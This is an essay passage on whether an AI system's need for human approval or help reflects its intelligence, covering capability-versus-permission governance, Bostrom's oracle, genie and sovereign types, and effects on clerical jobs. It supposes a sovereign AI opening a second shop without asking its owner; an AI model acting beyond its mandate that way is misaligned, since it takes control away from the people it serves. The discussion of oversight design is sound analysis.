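Permission can also depend on ability, because a manager may insist on approving payments after the system has made several bad ones. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents in a large enterprise, rates what an agent is technically able to do (its Autonomous Capability Level) separately from what it is allowed to do (its Allowed Autonomy Level). Capability informs the permission level but does not determine it. The least capable systems, which only return results when called, can go no higher than permission level A1, but the company can also keep a very capable agent at a low level. One can therefore infer little about an agent's ability from a long list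 of required approvals without knowing why the company imposed them.

Preferences differ from other missing information because the answer may not exist yet. An architect can find out how much a client has to spend, but the client may not know whether they want a big kitchen or a big garden until they see the drawings. However intelligent the architect is, they can't look up a decision the client hasn't made. A good architect can often predict what the client will like, and a good AI assistant should too, so a system that asks about every trivial choice may lack ability. Agents that leave such choices to their users have to detect reliably when a decision depends on the user's preferences, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

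Even the most intelligent systems may always need people's help with some decisions. OpenAI predicts in *Built for broad benefit* that deciding "what is worth doing" will be a key long-term role for people as AI systems become more capable.

A weaker form of the necessity argument works when a system needs help because it lacks ability. Human experts get stuck and ask colleagues for ideas, so needing help with the hardest problems can't rule out general intelligence. But if a system needs someone else's judgement across a wide range of tasks that trained people do alone, it lacks competence that people have.

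### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

A developer can also make a system wait for instructions, however intelligent it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world, and its aims may be broad and very long-term, according to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post that quotes the book.

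The three would handle the task in Suleyman's test, turning $100,000 into $1 million, differently. The oracle would explain how to do it, and its user would have to set up a shop, order the stock and pay the suppliers. The genie would run the shop, make the million and stop. A sovereign with a mandate to make its owner rich might go on to open a second shop without asking. The oracle leaves nearly all the action to its user, but it could be as intelligent as the sovereign. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that an oracle could be a rational agent that developers have constrained to act only by answering questions. It adds that anyone who can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI.

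A genie that waits after each command doesn't need help in the relevant sense, because it completes each task end to end and the next command is a new request. The oracle also does the whole task when asked to answer a question, but not when asked to run a shop.

Whether a system waits for commands is a poor indicator of how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is also an oracle, and it is superhuman at arithmetic. A thermostat keeps regulating the temperature for years without another command, while a genie that has just negotiated a difficult contract stops until someone gives it a new one. The genie may even need more intelligence because it has to interpret commands. Bostrom thinks a genie should ideally try to understand and obey its user's intentions rather than their exact words, and it can be very hard to work out what someone meant by a vague command.

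Despite the oracle example, a system that only gives advice might not be able to act even if its developers let it. Running a shop for months takes skills that a written plan doesn't test, such as keeping track of orders and recovering from mistakes. Before claiming that a cautious system could work alone, a developer should test it without its restrictions somewhere harmless, such as in a simulation.

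### Replacing workers

An employer may have little reason to care why a system needs help. Suppose the insurance company has ten clerks who together settle 200 claims a day. It buys a system that can settle every claim, but a person has to spend six minutes on each one. That comes to 20 hours of work a day, so the company still needs two and a half full-time workers. It has to pay them whether they spend the six minutes correcting mistakes or giving approvals that the law requires.

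The best argument for keeping "highly autonomous" in a definition like OpenAI's is that it helps predict how AI will affect jobs. An approval and a correction both take up a person's time, and a system that needs either for every task can't fully replace a worker. For this purpose, the total time people spend helping the system matters more than which of the four reasons it needs help for.

The reasons a system needs help still matter for predicting what happens next. If the clerks spend their six minutes on corrections, the company has to wait for a better system to reduce the work. If they spend it on approvals, a change in the law could let them check only one claim in ten. The work would then fall from 20 hours a day to two, a quarter of one worker's time, even though the system would be no more intelligent than before.

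A technology can also replace workers without being very intelligent. Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so measuring it against human abilities may be irrelevant to predicting its usefulness. For example, an online claims form can replace the clerk who typed in paper forms, without any understanding of insurance. Preparation can also reduce the intelligence a task requires. MIRI remarked in 2013 that an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, not expecting Google to map almost every road in advance.

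Testing whether a system works without help may therefore be a better way to predict its economic effect than to measure its intelligence. Johnson reports a related complaint from Chen and colleagues that industry leaders often judge AGI by profitability and demand perfect reliability, which nobody requires of an individual person. An insurer could reasonably refuse to let a system settle claims alone if it made one expensive mistake in a thousand. But some clerks make such mistakes more often, and their employers don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.
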